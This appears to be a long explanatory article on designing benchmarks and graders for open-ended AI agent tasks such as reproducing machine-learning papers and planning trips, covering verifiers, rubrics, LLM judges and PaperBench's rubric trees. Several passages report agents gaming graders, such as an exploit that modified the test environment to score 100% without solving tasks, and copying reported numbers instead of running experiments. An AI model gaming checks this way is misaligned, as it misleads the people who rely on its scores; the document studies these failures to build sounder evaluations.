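# Building benchmarks for open-ended agent tasks that are hard to grade automatically

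## Why some agent tasks are hard to grade automatically

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line, a browser or a database. Researchers and companies compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a method for scoring each agent's deliverable. A deliverable is what the agent hands in, such as a code repository, a travel plan or a report. The grader is whatever assigns the score.

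A grader can be a program, a person or another language model. A verifier is a program that checks a stated condition on the deliverable, such as whether a trip costs less than €2,000. A rubric is a written list of criteria, usually weighted, that a grader applies to the deliverable one at a time. An LLM judge is a large language model that grades the deliverable.

Many tasks people want to give agents are open-ended. They have many acceptable results, so comparing a result with a single stored answer cannot settle how good it is. For example, an agent may be asked to reproduce a published machine-learning paper by writing or repairing the code, running the experiments and trying to arrive at the reported results. Or it may be asked to plan a week's trip, finding flights, hotels and sights that fit together and suit the traveller's destination, budget and wishes. A program that checks either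 task is hard to write, even though both tasks produce numbers that a program can read.

### What automatic grading does well

The simplest verifier compares the agent's answer with a stored one, which is enough for a question like what a company earned last quarter. For programming tasks, benchmark builders use unit tests, short programs that run the agent's code and check the output. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 reported problems from real Python projects, a repair passes if the tests that used to fail now succeed and the others still do.

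When an agent acts on a company's records, a verifier can inspect those records directly. In the benchmark τ-bench, the agent acts as a service clerk for an airline or a shop and succeeds only if it leaves the database in the expected state, as *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) explains. This is a good way to catch false claims of success, because if an agent says it cancelled a flight but didn't, the reservation will still be in the database.

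*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, describes such graders as fast, cheap, reproducible and easy to debug, and recommends using them wherever possible. But they depend on three conditions: somebody must know the right answer or end state before the agent starts, the task text must contain everything the verifier will check, and checking must take much less effort than doing the task. A sudoku meets all three, and Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives it as an example of a task that takes long to solve and almost no time to check. Reproduction and holiday tasks meet these conditions much less fully.

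### Where the assumptions fail

Comparing an agent's output with a known answer works poorly when a task has many good solutions. A family of four could spend a week in Portugal in a great many good ways, and a stored itinerary would match almost none of them. Two competent programmers will write different repositories for the same paper, and their experiments will give slightly different numbers. *ReplicationBench* (2025), a benchmark built on astrophysics papers, therefore has the papers' authors set a tolerance around each value to allow for differences between equally correct implementations. A tolerance can't account for differences in the structure of a program or a plan. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *VerifierBench* that an agent needs to find only one valid solution, while the verifier must accept every valid solution and reject the rest.

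A known answer can also stop being true. Prices change, museums close for repairs, and airlines drop routes. Tasks can break in a similar way in CORE-Bench, where agents rerun the released code of published papers. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that one task had to be removed because the dataset's web address no longer worked. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) audits five benchmarks, one of which runs its tasks on the open web. In that benchmark, 21.7% of the audited failures came from broken tasks, with causes including dead search engines and CAPTCHA walls.

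Travel benchmarks have avoided this problem in two ways. *TripScore* (Qu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses a frozen snapshot of real flights, hotels and attractions. *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses an artificial world of 212,530 records, generated so that prices, coordinates and timetables agree with each other. Each approach keeps the correct answers fixed, but nobody can book the planned trips.

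Even when a task has a stable answer, comparing an agent's result with it gives only a pass or a fail, and long tasks often end in partial success. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gave four agents 100 machine-learning papers to reproduce. None of the agents was a Claude, GPT or Gemini model. On the 33 papers released with code and data but no trained model, full reproduction rates ranged only from 15% to 27% across the agents. The agents differed far more when partial reproductions were also counted. DeepSeek-V4-Flash achieved at least a partial reproduction on 22 papers, while MiniMax-M2.7 did so on 9.

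TREK's main score counts only plans that are right on every applicable dimension of the nine it checks. The best model, GPT-5.6, produced such plans on 46.2% of the solvable tasks, although its pass rate on eight of the nine dimensions was at least 86.7%. Under this rule, a sound plan with one unsuitable hotel scores the same as an empty page. That may be fair for a traveller who needs that hotel to be suitable, but it discards most of the information that would help a researcher tell whether agents are improving.

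The assumption that the task text is complete is less reliable, because people leave out what seems obvious to them. Qu and colleagues, who work at the travel company Trip.com, looked at what its users type. Of more than 300,000 requests in one month, 39.3% gave little more than a destination and a length of stay, and 38.3% were free text. Only 22.4% of users ticked the detailed list of constraints assumed in earlier benchmarks. Someone who asks for five days in Rome with an 80-year-old mother may not write "no four-hour walks", but would still be unhappy with an itinerary that included one.

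Scientific papers have the same gaps. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) had to supplement each of the 20 papers in *PaperBench* with clarifications from the paper's authors. Salunkhe and colleagues needed to know how much computing each of their chosen experiments would take, but could read it directly from the paper in only 20 of 100 cases.

A grader that ignores unwritten requirements will pass plans that no one would follow, but one that enforces them may fail an agent for not guessing them. Anthropic describes an example of the second problem from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The task asked for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests looked for it in one particular place. Anthropic's rule is that everything the grader checks should be clear from the task description. That is sensible for file paths, but it cannot be the only rule for travel tasks,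 where a good part of the job is working out what the customer did not say.

Even a complete list of requirements would not capture everything that makes a result good. *TravelEval* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows two plans that both meet the constraints of the same request, although one follows a much worse route. A rule can detect this fault by comparing the route with the shortest possible one, as *TravelEval* does, but other differences in quality are matters of judgement. Qu and colleagues showed 203 travel experts pairs of itineraries that had all passed feasibility checks and asked which was better. Any two experts agreed about 72% of the time, with a kappa of 0.54, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If experts differ this often, no rule will reproduce all of their verdicts. Similarly, code can pass its tests and still be unacceptable to a project's maintainers.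 Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* sets out to measure whether maintainers would accept the code.

The last difficulty is that thorough checking can take too long. Wei observes that checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it. The strictest check on a reproduction is to run all the experiments again. Reading the work closely is also slow: Starace and colleagues found that an expert could need tens of hours to grade a single attempt at a task that takes experts several days or more. Salunkhe and colleagues use an LLM judge that reads the logs and recomputes results from the saved files but never repeats the experiment. The only full test of a trip plan is to take the trip, but Chen and colleagues simulate it instead, including the queues.

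### Rejecting good results and accepting bad ones

A grader can reject a good result or accept a bad one, and both errors happen in both domains.

In CORE-Bench, the agent has to rerun a paper's code and report the resulting numbers. Anthropic found that the verifier marked "96.12" as wrong in one case because the expected value was 96.124991…. A verifier that checks only the number can also easily make the opposite mistake and pass an agent that ran nothing and copied the accuracy from the paper into its results file. Salunkhe and colleagues guard against this by tracing every number back to the run that produced it and giving copied numbers a score of zero.

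The travel cases come from τ-bench and its successor τ²-bench. In one flight-booking task, Claude Opus 4.5 used a loophole in the airline's policy to find a better solution for the customer than the task's author had in mind. The verifier marked it as a failure, though an airline might agree with that grade. In other tasks the agent should refuse the request, for example because the ticket is non-refundable, so the correct final database is unchanged. An agent that does nothing also leaves the database unchanged, and *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that such an agent passes 38% of the airline tasks.

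Audits mostly find wrongful rejections, but the two described here started from failures, so they could not find wrongful passes or show which error is more common. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject working code. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* reports that 15.3% of the failures it audited were wrong verdicts, including the broken tasks.

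Yin and colleagues avoid this bias. They prepared 4,993 solutions to 222 tasks, each known to be valid or invalid, and ran them through verifiers written by 19 models. Depending on the model, the verifiers accepted between 21% and 70% of the valid solutions and rejected between 79% and 96% of the invalid ones. So verifiers do seem to err towards rejection, at least when models write them. A verifier that rejects too much can also look rigorous. On tasks graded by interactions or final state, verifiers written by GPT-5.6-sol accepted none of the deliberate attempts to cheat, but they also accepted only 23% of the valid solutions.

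Wrongful rejections limit the highest score an agent can get, and builders may not notice the limit until an agent gets near it. When the CORE-Bench team built their benchmark, the best agents scored around 20%, so the faults in the grading hardly showed. Claude Opus 4.5 later scored 78%. After the team regraded eight of its answers as correct and dropped the task with the dead link, its score rose to 95%.

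Wrongful acceptances are rarer than wrongful rejections in these audits, but a single one can be worse because an agent that finds the gap can exploit it repeatedly. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, cite an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified and two other benchmarks without solving any task, because the agent could modify the environment in which the tests ran. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) counts 28 defects in its own verifiers, of which 24 rejected good work and 2 accepted bad work. One of those 2 gave full marks to a fluid-dynamics program that evaluated formulas printed in the task's specification instead of running a simulation.

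### Checks that nobody has written yet

Often an agent task is hard to grade automatically only because nobody has written the grading program yet. Wei notes that preparation can make grading easy, since a hard competition problem is trivial to grade with an answer key, as is tedious code with enough test cases. Much of the work of building a benchmark is this kind of preparation.

For example, "Reproduce this paper" is too vague for a program to check. In RECLAIM, Salunkhe and colleagues replace it, before any agent starts, with the cheapest experiment in the paper that still supports its central claim. For a paper on tuning image-and-text models, the target is an accuracy of 79.42%, within a tolerance, on one standard set of satellite images. A program can compare numbers like that, but finding out where the agent's number came from takes further work, and the rest of the paper isn't scored.

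Qi and colleagues do the same for the needs a traveller leaves unstated, which seem much harder to check automatically. They define 13 types of traveller, such as elderly people or families with children, and list the facilities that a suitable hotel or attraction must have for each type. The verifier then only has to compare two lists. Their benchmark needs no LLM judge, whereas TravelPlanner, an older benchmark in the same field, relies on a language model to put each plan into a fixed format before its scripts can read it. They also supply a reference answer for each of the 800 tasks that gets full marks from the verifier, which shows that every task can be passed. The method is limited by its lists, since the benchmark includes no travellers whose needs fall outside the 13 types.

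Sometimes converting a task into conditions that can be checked automatically goes too far. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) criticises IFEval, a widely used test of whether models follow instructions, because its conditions, such as the absence of commas, were chosen for being easy to check. A response can meet them and still be incoherent.

Because verifiers take a lot of work to write by hand, researchers have begun to have models write them. Zhang and colleagues built a system that does this, and they give it rules that the task text leaves out. Its verifiers agree with the official verdicts at a kappa of 0.79 on τ²-bench and 0.47 on Terminal-Bench. Agreement may well improve quickly, but for now a builder would still want to test each model-written verifier on several different correct solutions, as Yin and colleagues recommend.

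Benchmark builders cannot prepare a reference answer for some tasks. *Into the Unknown* (2026) notes that research benchmarks grade against something that exists because a human has already done the work. Nobody has done that work for an unsolved problem. Builders also cannot prepare a reference answer for preferences on which travel experts disagree.

### Four ways of grading what remains

Programs can still check parts of a task that they can't grade completely. For example, a script can confirm that code runs, or that every hotel in a travel plan exists and each museum is open at the time of the visit. These checks rule out unacceptable work well, but they are poor at distinguishing decent work from excellent work.

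A rubric splits the task into criteria that a grader can judge separately, so an answer can earn partial credit. It can also include requirements that the request didn't state. Mehta and colleagues have domain experts write between 10 and 40 criteria for each task. They warn that carelessly designed rubrics can give partial credit to answers that are confidently wrong.

Experts can instead judge the result as a whole, either accepting or rejecting it, or choosing the better of two results. They notice faults that no one thought to put in a rubric. But they are slow and expensive, and they do not always agree, as the travel experts showed.

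The fourth way to grade is with an LLM judge, which may apply a rubric, compare two results or audit the logs of a run. It can read far more material than a person has time for. The main drawback, according to El Filali and Bedar (2026) in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, is that the scores inherit the judging model's biases and blind spots, so someone has to compare its verdicts with human ones.

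Most benchmarks for open-ended work combine several grading methods. *LH-Bench* (Gupta and Chandwani, 2026) includes tasks such as turning a design file into a working website. It uses scripts to confirm that the site builds, LLM judges with rubrics written by experienced engineers to grade the work, and human preferences as an independent comparison. In Qu and colleagues' travel benchmark, a plan must first pass feasibility checks. Rules and an LLM judge then score its quality, with weights fitted to experts' choices between pairs of plans. The experts saw only plans that had passed the checks, so they spent no time on errors that a script could find.

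## Choosing the tasks and the form of the answer

A benchmark builder first has to decide what claim the score should support. "Agents can reproduce research" could mean that an agent can rerun a paper's released code, which CORE-Bench tests, or that it can write the code from the text of the paper, which PaperBench requires. An agent that does the first reliably might still fail at the second. The choice affects which papers are suitable, what the agent receives and what it has to submit.

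### Stating the claim

Construct validity is how well a score measures the ability it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well the builders of language-model benchmarks deal with it. They used a keyword search to narrow 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing to 2,189. GPT-4o mini screened out papers that did not introduce a suitable benchmark, leaving 522. Then 29 experts read those and kept 445. For each paper, the experts recorded what the benchmark was supposed to measure, the tasks, the scoring and the claims.

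Most of the papers (78.2%) defined the ability they meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 39.3% took at least some of their material from easily available data. To score answers, 81.3% of the benchmarks used exact matching at least some of the time, and 17.1% used an LLM judge. Only 16.0% gave uncertainty estimates or ran statistical tests when comparing results. About half (53.4%) offered evidence that the benchmark measured the intended ability.

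These percentages are rough. One reviewer coded most of the papers alone, and on the 46 that two people read, their chance-corrected agreement was 0.52. The sample also stops in 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, so it is weak evidence about the agent benchmarks of 2026.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations: define the ability being tested, measure nothing else, choose representative tasks, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for test material leaking into training data, use statistics, analyse the errors, and argue openly for the benchmark's validity. Benchmark builders have to settle the first three before writing any tasks. Bean and colleagues' example of unrepresentative tasks is a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Such an exam uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score would not predict how well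 the model handles large numbers.

"Measure nothing else" is hard to follow with agents, because an agent is a model plus a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and runs its loop. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 77 everyday jobs, such as comparing products and planning trips. At the same effort setting, GPT-5.6 Luna passed 22% of the tasks in a harness called Goose and 13% in one called Qwen Code, so a single pass rate for the model would be wrong for at least one of the harnesses.

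Their definition of the ability is a good model for other benchmark builders. A task counts as satisfactorily completed if the work meets the stated requirements, is usable for its purpose and supports its important claims with evidence. They exclude the user's personal satisfaction and any preferences the user never expressed, so readers know that a high score does not mean the user would be happy with the work.

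It also helps to name, at this stage, the existing benchmarks whose scores should agree with the new ones. Models that do well on one benchmark should tend to do well on another that measures the same ability, and their scores should be less closely related to their scores on tests of something else. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats these two conditions as the core of construct validity.

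### Where the tasks come from

Published work is an obvious source for reproduction tasks because the problems are real and have already been solved, which gives a result to compare with. But journals and conferences mostly publish what worked, so tasks drawn from them underrepresent failed approaches. PaperBench is more selective still, using only papers that were spotlight or oral presentations at one conference. Models may also have seen the paper or its code in training.

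A builder can correct for the bias towards success by looking for recorded failures. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes Graveyard Bench, which draws on medical practices that later trials overturned, clinical trials that failed to support their hypothesis, and psychology findings that did not replicate. The agent proposes a research idea, and the grader checks whether the record has already ruled it out.

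Tasks can also come from templates. A program picks a city, a budget and a number of travellers at random and puts them into a fixed sentence. The builder can make as many tasks as needed, control their difficulty and replace them when they leak. But random combinations may not resemble what anyone wants. Most Trip.com users, for example, don't fill in the detailed constraints that earlier travel benchmarks assumed. A thousand tasks from one template may also test little more than ten do, because they share the same structure.

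Benchmark builders can take tasks from logs of real requests, which show how people phrase things and what they leave out. Every task in *ShellBench* (2026), for example, comes from a request that a real user made in a personal context. But logs cover only the users of one product, who ask for what they think it can do. If agents are bad at booking group travel, people may stop asking for it, and the hardest requests disappear from the sample. Privacy also often prevents a company from publishing the logs, so outsiders cannot inspect the tasks.

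Professionals' past work can supply longer and harder tasks. For *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) recruited more than 250 experts, who uploaded projects that had taken them days or weeks. To avoid covering only fields where it had contacts, the team started from the US government's classification of occupations, grouped the computer-based ones into 55 fields and found tasks for all of them. The selection is still biased in other ways, because experts can share only work that isn't confidential and the team rejected projects whose results it could not check.

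Models can also write the tasks. *SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts from "skills", written procedures that people publish for agents to follow. For each skill, a model finds suitable files on the web, searches 20 public forums for how people describe such problems, and writes a task from both. Two human experts then correct the grading criteria. The method produced 842 tasks across five domains, far more than most teams could write by hand. It covers only work for which someone has published a skill, and the team dropped skills that need a graphical interface or a private service.

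### Letting models build the benchmark

Some researchers have let a model design most of the benchmark. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li and colleagues had Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 build benchmarks of ten tasks each. Claude Opus 5 scored 98.0 out of 100 on the benchmark that Muse Spark built without human direction. It scored 83.1 when a person specified in one sentence that the benchmark should test whether a rebuttal answers a reviewer's criticism, and 65.9 when Muse Spark was given detailed instructions and a selected set of sources. The comparison is rough because the undirected benchmark came from a single run, on a subject Muse Spark chose itself.

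A low score alone could not show that the benchmark was good, because impossible tasks also produce low scores, so the team had an LLM judge review each version. In one case, it found that the evidence files gave away the answers. In another, the model had cited a textbook chapter but saved a university's home page instead.

*TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses models to turn logs into tests of a particular bad habit, such as retrying a failed command without reading the error. A developer describes the habit in ordinary language. A program searches the logs for places where the habit may have occurred, and a cheap model reads those places to confirm that it did. The system cuts each log just before the bad decision, and the model under test writes the next turn. Three LLM judges score that turn from 0 to 5 against a rubric for the habit, and it passes if the average score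 is at least 4. The system produced 107 benchmarks with 4,125 test cases from 252,557 sessions.

Two annotators checked each of 100 sampled cases, and both confirmed the requested habit in 84. On those 84, the judges agreed with people on 81% of pass or fail decisions, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. This is encouraging, but the figure leaves out the 16 doubtful cases and is not corrected for chance. If the sample's pass rate matched the overall rate of about 27%, two graders passing responses at random at that rate would agree about 61% of the time.

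The benchmarks measure whether a model responds well in a situation where another model went wrong, not how often it misbehaves. Across all the benchmarks, 38.1% of failed responses showed the bad habit, while 57.0% avoided it but fell short of the rubric in some other way. Models passed only 6.9% of the cases on protecting secrets, but that does not mean they exposed secrets in the other 93%. Most of the logs came from ByteDance's Doubao models, which may put a newer Doubao model in the test at a disadvantage.

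*Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Meta that builds coding benchmarks from the company's merged code changes. An LLM grader compares the tested model's code with the code that engineers merged. The agent accepts a benchmark only if supposedly stronger models beat weaker ones by at least 5 percentage points and every pass rate is between 10% and 85%. Otherwise it revises the benchmark, starting with the selection of code changes and adjusting the pass threshold last. It may not adjust the grader to produce the expected ranking of models, and a person reviews every benchmark it accepts.

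This is circular, since the agent keeps revising until the models rank in the expected order. The team therefore tested the finished benchmarks on comparisons that had not been used to build them. GPT-5.5 passed 65.8% of tasks and GPT-5.4 passed 60.5%. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 60.6% at high reasoning effort and 54.4% at low effort. Both differences were in the expected direction and statistically significant.

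A grader can rank models correctly without judging their work. The team deliberately built a grader that read only the agent's own account of its work, not the code, and it still ranked the models correctly. The team's checks caught this grader only because it passed between 90% and 96% of each model's work, above the permitted range.

In an expert review, three engineers examined 30 tasks, with one engineer per task, and rated 40 of 58 verdicts correct, 13 arguable and 5 wrong. All five wrong verdicts rejected the agent's work for lacking details that the task description had never mentioned. The ranking checks could not find this fault because a fault like this can lower every model's score by the same amount and leave the order unchanged.

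*EvalBuilder* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested whether models can build a cheap benchmark that ranks other models in the same order as an expensive one. Five models each had up to 16 hours to imitate SWE-bench Verified and up to another 16 to imitate Terminal-Bench 2.1. They could see the expensive benchmark's scores for seven models, but the researchers withheld the scores for three others. The ten resulting benchmarks ordered between 41% and 69% of model pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's imitation of SWE-bench Verified correctly ordered 70% of pairs among the seven models with visible scores, but only 14% of pairs that included a withheld model.

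With ten models there are at most 45 pairs, so a few reversals change these figures a lot. The builders included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and newer models may do better. Agreement with SWE-bench Verified is also a limited goal, because OpenAI found faulty tests in it. Even with these limits, the comparison with *Benchmark Factory* suggests that models are currently more useful for finding and preparing real tasks than for deciding what a benchmark should contain. Its agent selected real code changes with a known solution, whereas the EvalBuilder models had to invent the tasks and the grading. Either way, it helps to keep some models out of construction and use them to test the result.

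### Reshaping the task so that a program can check it

After finding a source of tasks, the builder must decide how much to change them to make grading easier. The mildest change is to freeze the environment, as the travel benchmarks with stored or artificial data do. *EverydayBench* instead grades claims against live web pages. When Huang and colleagues graded the same finished work again after 30 days, the mean score had dropped from 69.0% to 61.4%, though the ranking of three agents stayed the same when they were run afresh. Freezing the data would stop this drift, but the agent would never have to notice that a hotel has closed or a price has gone up.

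A builder can also require a structured file, with separate fields for details such as the hotel's price and the arrival time, so that a program can read the answer directly. But the score may then start to measure form-filling. *EverydayBench* gives zero to any output that breaks the required format. Six low-cost configurations failed to deliver a valid file in 7.1% of runs, compared with 0.3% for four leading ones. Some of the gap between the two groups therefore comes from the file format, which a human customer might hardly notice. Bean and colleagues recommend testing formatting skill separately and allowing retries.

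For some research tasks, the builder can score the agent on how much it improves a number, such as a program's running time or a model's error rate, instead of judging the quality of its work directly. RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning research engineering, uses such performance metrics. SilentTrain Bench, from *Aligning Autoresearch*, gives the agent training code with a bug that causes no error message but makes the trained model worse, and scores the agent on whether its repair restores the performance. The agent can fix the bug in any way, and partial improvements can earn partial credit. But these tasks don't test whether the agent can choose the goal and the measure, which is a large part of research. The score also doesn't show whether the agent understood why its change worked, and an agent may find a way to raise it without doing the intended work.

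Another option is to ask questions that are hard to answer but easy to check, as BrowseComp does for web research. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), people wrote its 1,266 questions to have short, easily verified answers and confirmed that the models of the time could not find them. However, the agent does not have to weigh conflicting sources, decide what matters or write a report, which is most of what a client would want from a research assistant. Choosing questions that current models fail also makes the set harder than ordinary research, so a score of 50% would not mean that the agent fails half of ordinary research requests.

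Short answers leak easily too. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) points out that BrowseComp's questions and answers increasingly appear in papers, leaderboards and logs, where a search agent could find the answer without doing the research.

*Agents' Last Exam* applies automatic grading to professional work. Sun and colleagues reject any task that can only be graded by asking a model whether the result looks right, and the task's designers must rework it until there is something definite to check. In their example of a role-playing game, "design a game with monsters" is unacceptable, but "reproduce this existing game" is fine, because a program can make the same moves in both versions and compare the maps, characters and events. The second task may still take days of skilled work, but it no longer involves designing a game.

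Most of the tasks use what the team calls gate-and-score. A program first checks a required condition, for example that a cutting machine's tool will not collide with anything. Work that fails this check scores zero; otherwise, the program measures its quality, such as how accurately the machine would cut the surface. A minority of tasks, including some with video clips or rendered scenes, need a model judge, which answers narrow yes-or-no questions about what is visible.

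Grading only the finished file also means that a good score can't show that agents can operate the software professionals use. About a third of the public tasks name a graphical program as the main tool, but agents often wrote scripts instead of using it. That may be fine for a client who only wants the file.

Some professional work can't be handled this way. The tasks in *DAYJOB* (2026) end in documents such as appeal letters, credit memos and audit papers. A program can check the figures in a credit memo, but not whether its argument would convince a lender. GDPval keeps such tasks open-ended and has experts compare the model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. This preserves more of the original task, but experts have to spend additional hours grading every new model.

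### Fixing the standard instead of the answer

*EverydayBench* shows that a builder can leave the answer open and still use programs for much of the grading. Before any agent starts, the team sets the conditions an acceptable result must meet, 7.6 per task on average. In one task, the agent must find studio flats to rent. It may recommend any one to three flats, as long as the monthly costs add up correctly and stay within the limit, and each flat's own listing confirms the rent and the date it becomes available.

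Huang and colleagues send each condition to one of three kinds of grader. Programs check what they can settle from the submission alone, such as arithmetic. A source check compares factual claims with the web pages that the agent cites, and marks a claim as unverified, rather than false, if the page won't load. An LLM judge uses written descriptions of poor, partial and full answers to assess the rest, such as whether a recommendation accounts for the user's trade-offs.

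At least three people agree on the conditions for each task. The conditions include needs that a user would expect the agent to recognise, such as advice on cold weather for someone moving from Florida to Minnesota. The group then tests the grading on good and bad results and revises it until it accepts different valid answers.

The team compared both model-based graders with two human annotators. For the source check, the model agreed with the annotators at a kappa of 0.71, and the annotators agreed with each other at 0.81. For the judge, the figures were 0.63 and 0.64. The judge therefore agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, while the source check fell short of that level. Even with better agreement, the source check would show only that a page supports the claim, and the page itself may be wrong.

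The judge receives the findings of the programs and source checks as information, and no single finding can fail a task. This prevents one dead link from failing an otherwise useful plan, but a lenient judge could also pass a plan that is over budget. For essential conditions, the gate in *Agents' Last Exam* is safer.

### Working through one task

Suppose a builder wants to support the claim that an agent can plan a group trip well enough for an organiser to book it without redoing the work. Requests from administrators at several institutions would be a better source than random templates, since they would show what organisers actually ask for and forget to mention. One task might read:

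"Plan a two-day retreat near Lyon in May for twelve researchers travelling from Geneva. One of us uses a wheelchair. The budget is €9,000. Recommend a venue and a fallback, and write a one-page note that our director can approve."

A task such as choosing a venue has many good answers, so the builder should fix the requirements and leave the choice of venue open. The builder can first check whether a program could verify each requirement from the deliverable alone, and if not, whether a cited page could confirm it. A person or an LLM judge needs to grade the remaining requirements.

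| Requirement | Grader | What the grader does |
|---|---|---|
| Each option costs no more than €9,000 | Program | Adds up the itemised prices in the submitted file |
| The dates are in May and the group arrives before the first session | Program | Compares the dates and times in the file |
| The prices, train times and free dates are real | Source check | Compares each one with the page the agent cites |
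| The venue is accessible by wheelchair | Source check, then a person | Finds the venue's statement, then decides whether it covers the bedrooms as well as the meeting room |
| The timetable leaves enough time for meals, rest and moving between places | LLM judge or person | Compares the plan with written examples of good and poor timetables |
| The note gives the director enough information to decide | LLM judge or person | Looks for the cost, the main risk and the reason for the choice |

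The budget and wheelchair access should be pass-or-fail checks, because this group can't use a plan that fails either one, however pleasant the venue is. A slightly wrong train time can lose some credit without failing the whole plan. The source check should save each page as soon as the agent finishes, so that a later price change doesn't make a correct plan look wrong.

The task still has unstated needs. Some of the twelve probably don't eat meat, and an experienced organiser would ask the venue about meatless options. If the builder wants to measure whether agents account for this, the rubric should include it as an unstated need. Otherwise, the builder should state it in the request or have the grader ignore it.

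Before writing more tasks like this one, the builder should test the grading on a few very different plans. A hotel in the city and a rented farmhouse could both be good choices. If the program rejects the farmhouse because the file has a field for the price per room but none for the price of a whole house, the file format needs to change. An empty file should fail, and so should a neat plan with invented prices. If the judge can't reliably tell a good timetable from an exhausting one, the builder could supply a fixed timetable and ask only for the venue and transport. The builder could then claim to test only how well an agent finds and costs a trip that somebody else has scheduled.

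## Breaking the reproduction of a research paper into gradable parts

Reproducing a machine-learning paper can involve hundreds of requirements, compared with six for the retreat near Lyon, because each reported number depends on a dataset, a model, a training procedure and a list of settings. PaperBench, which Starace and colleagues released at OpenAI in April 2025, is an attempt to list all of these requirements and grade each one separately.

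For each paper, the agent must write from scratch a code repository that repeats the paper's experiments. The repository must contain a script, reproduce.sh, that runs everything in order. The agent gets the paper and some clarifications but never sees the rubric, so it has to work out what to reproduce.

### Choosing the papers and filling their gaps

Starace and colleagues started with the spotlight and oral papers of ICML 2024, a major machine-learning conference. They used GPT-4o to remove papers without substantial experiments and papers that needed several machines, a closed model such as GPT-4, or new data from human participants. They also removed papers whose authors seemed unlikely to be able to collaborate, for instance because most worked at commercial labs. They then approached 42 authors, and 20 agreed to help.

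These filters make the tasks feasible, but they exclude much of large companies' work and anything that needs a computing cluster. So a high score would not show that an agent can reproduce the research behind the largest AI models.

Two research engineers drafted each rubric, and their colleagues reviewed it several times before one of the paper's authors checked it. The process took several weeks per paper. The agent receives an addendum with the author's clarifications and a list of any parts of the paper it can skip. Some papers have a second addendum that only the grader sees, with reference information for judging the attempt.

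The addendum makes the task easier than working from the published text alone, so a PaperBench score measures how well an agent reproduces a paper with some help from its author.

### The tree and its leaves

Each rubric is a tree. The root criterion is that the agent has reproduced the paper's core contributions. The next level might have one node per contribution, and the levels below go into finer detail. The team kept splitting nodes until an expert who knew the paper could check each end point, or leaf, in less than 15 minutes. The grader marks each leaf as pass or fail. The 20 rubrics have 8,316 leaves in total, with between 69 and 1,963 in each.

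There are three types of leaf. The PaperBench paper gives examples from a study that predicts which old examples a language model will get wrong after somebody corrects it on new ones:

- A code development leaf checks whether the repository contains a correct implementation of something, such as code that generates a particular model's answers on a test set and scores them.
- An execution leaf checks whether something ran, such as the evaluation of one prediction method on every model and dataset in a table.
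- A result match leaf checks whether the outcome agrees with the paper. In the example, removing one component of the prediction method has to make the predictions worse in every setup.

Each node also has a weight that reflects its importance compared with the other nodes under the same parent. The grading program scores each parent as the weighted average of its children's scores. It repeats this up to the root, whose score is the final result.

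Here is a small invented rubric for a paper that claims a new training method beats the standard one on three datasets. The weights are in brackets.

| Branch | Leaf | Type | Verdict | Share of total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods written (2) | Data preparation (1) | Code | Fail | 10% |
| Methods written (2) | New training method (2) | Code | Pass | 20% |
| Methods written (2) | Standard training method (1) | Code | Pass | 10% |
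| Experiments run (2) | Standard method trained on all three datasets (1) | Execution | Pass | 20% |
| Experiments run (2) | New method trained on all three datasets (1) | Execution | Fail | 20% |
| Claim supported (1) | New method beats the standard one on all three datasets (1) | Result | Fail | 20% |

The first branch scores (1 × 0 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 1) / 4 = 0.75, the second scores 0.5 and the third scores 0. The total is (2 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) / 5 = 0.5, or 50%.

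A leaf's share of the total depends on its own weight and the weights above it. The "Experiments run" branch would still be worth 40% if it were split into 200 leaves. Similarly, one paper in PaperBench has almost a quarter of all the leaves but counts for only a twentieth of the main score, because that score is an average over papers.

The example also shares a flaw with PaperBench. The grader scores each leaf separately, so the standard method earns its execution credit even though the data preparation was wrong. Starace and colleagues order the nodes so that later ones depend on earlier ones, but the rubric doesn't record which earlier nodes each one needs. They suggest that future rubrics could include a dependency graph.

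### Why code alone is not enough

In principle, result match leaves would be enough, since reproducing a paper means matching its results. But the agents of 2025 passed almost none of these leaves, so nearly every agent would have scored zero. Starace and colleagues added the other two types so that scores would rise gradually as agents improved. An agent can earn credit for correct code that it failed to run, or for an experiment that ran but gave the wrong result.

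A rubric needs more than code leaves because a grader can't reliably tell whether code is perfect by reading it, even though perfect code would run and produce the right results. A sign error in a formula or a wrongly split dataset may be easy to miss in the code but obvious in the output.

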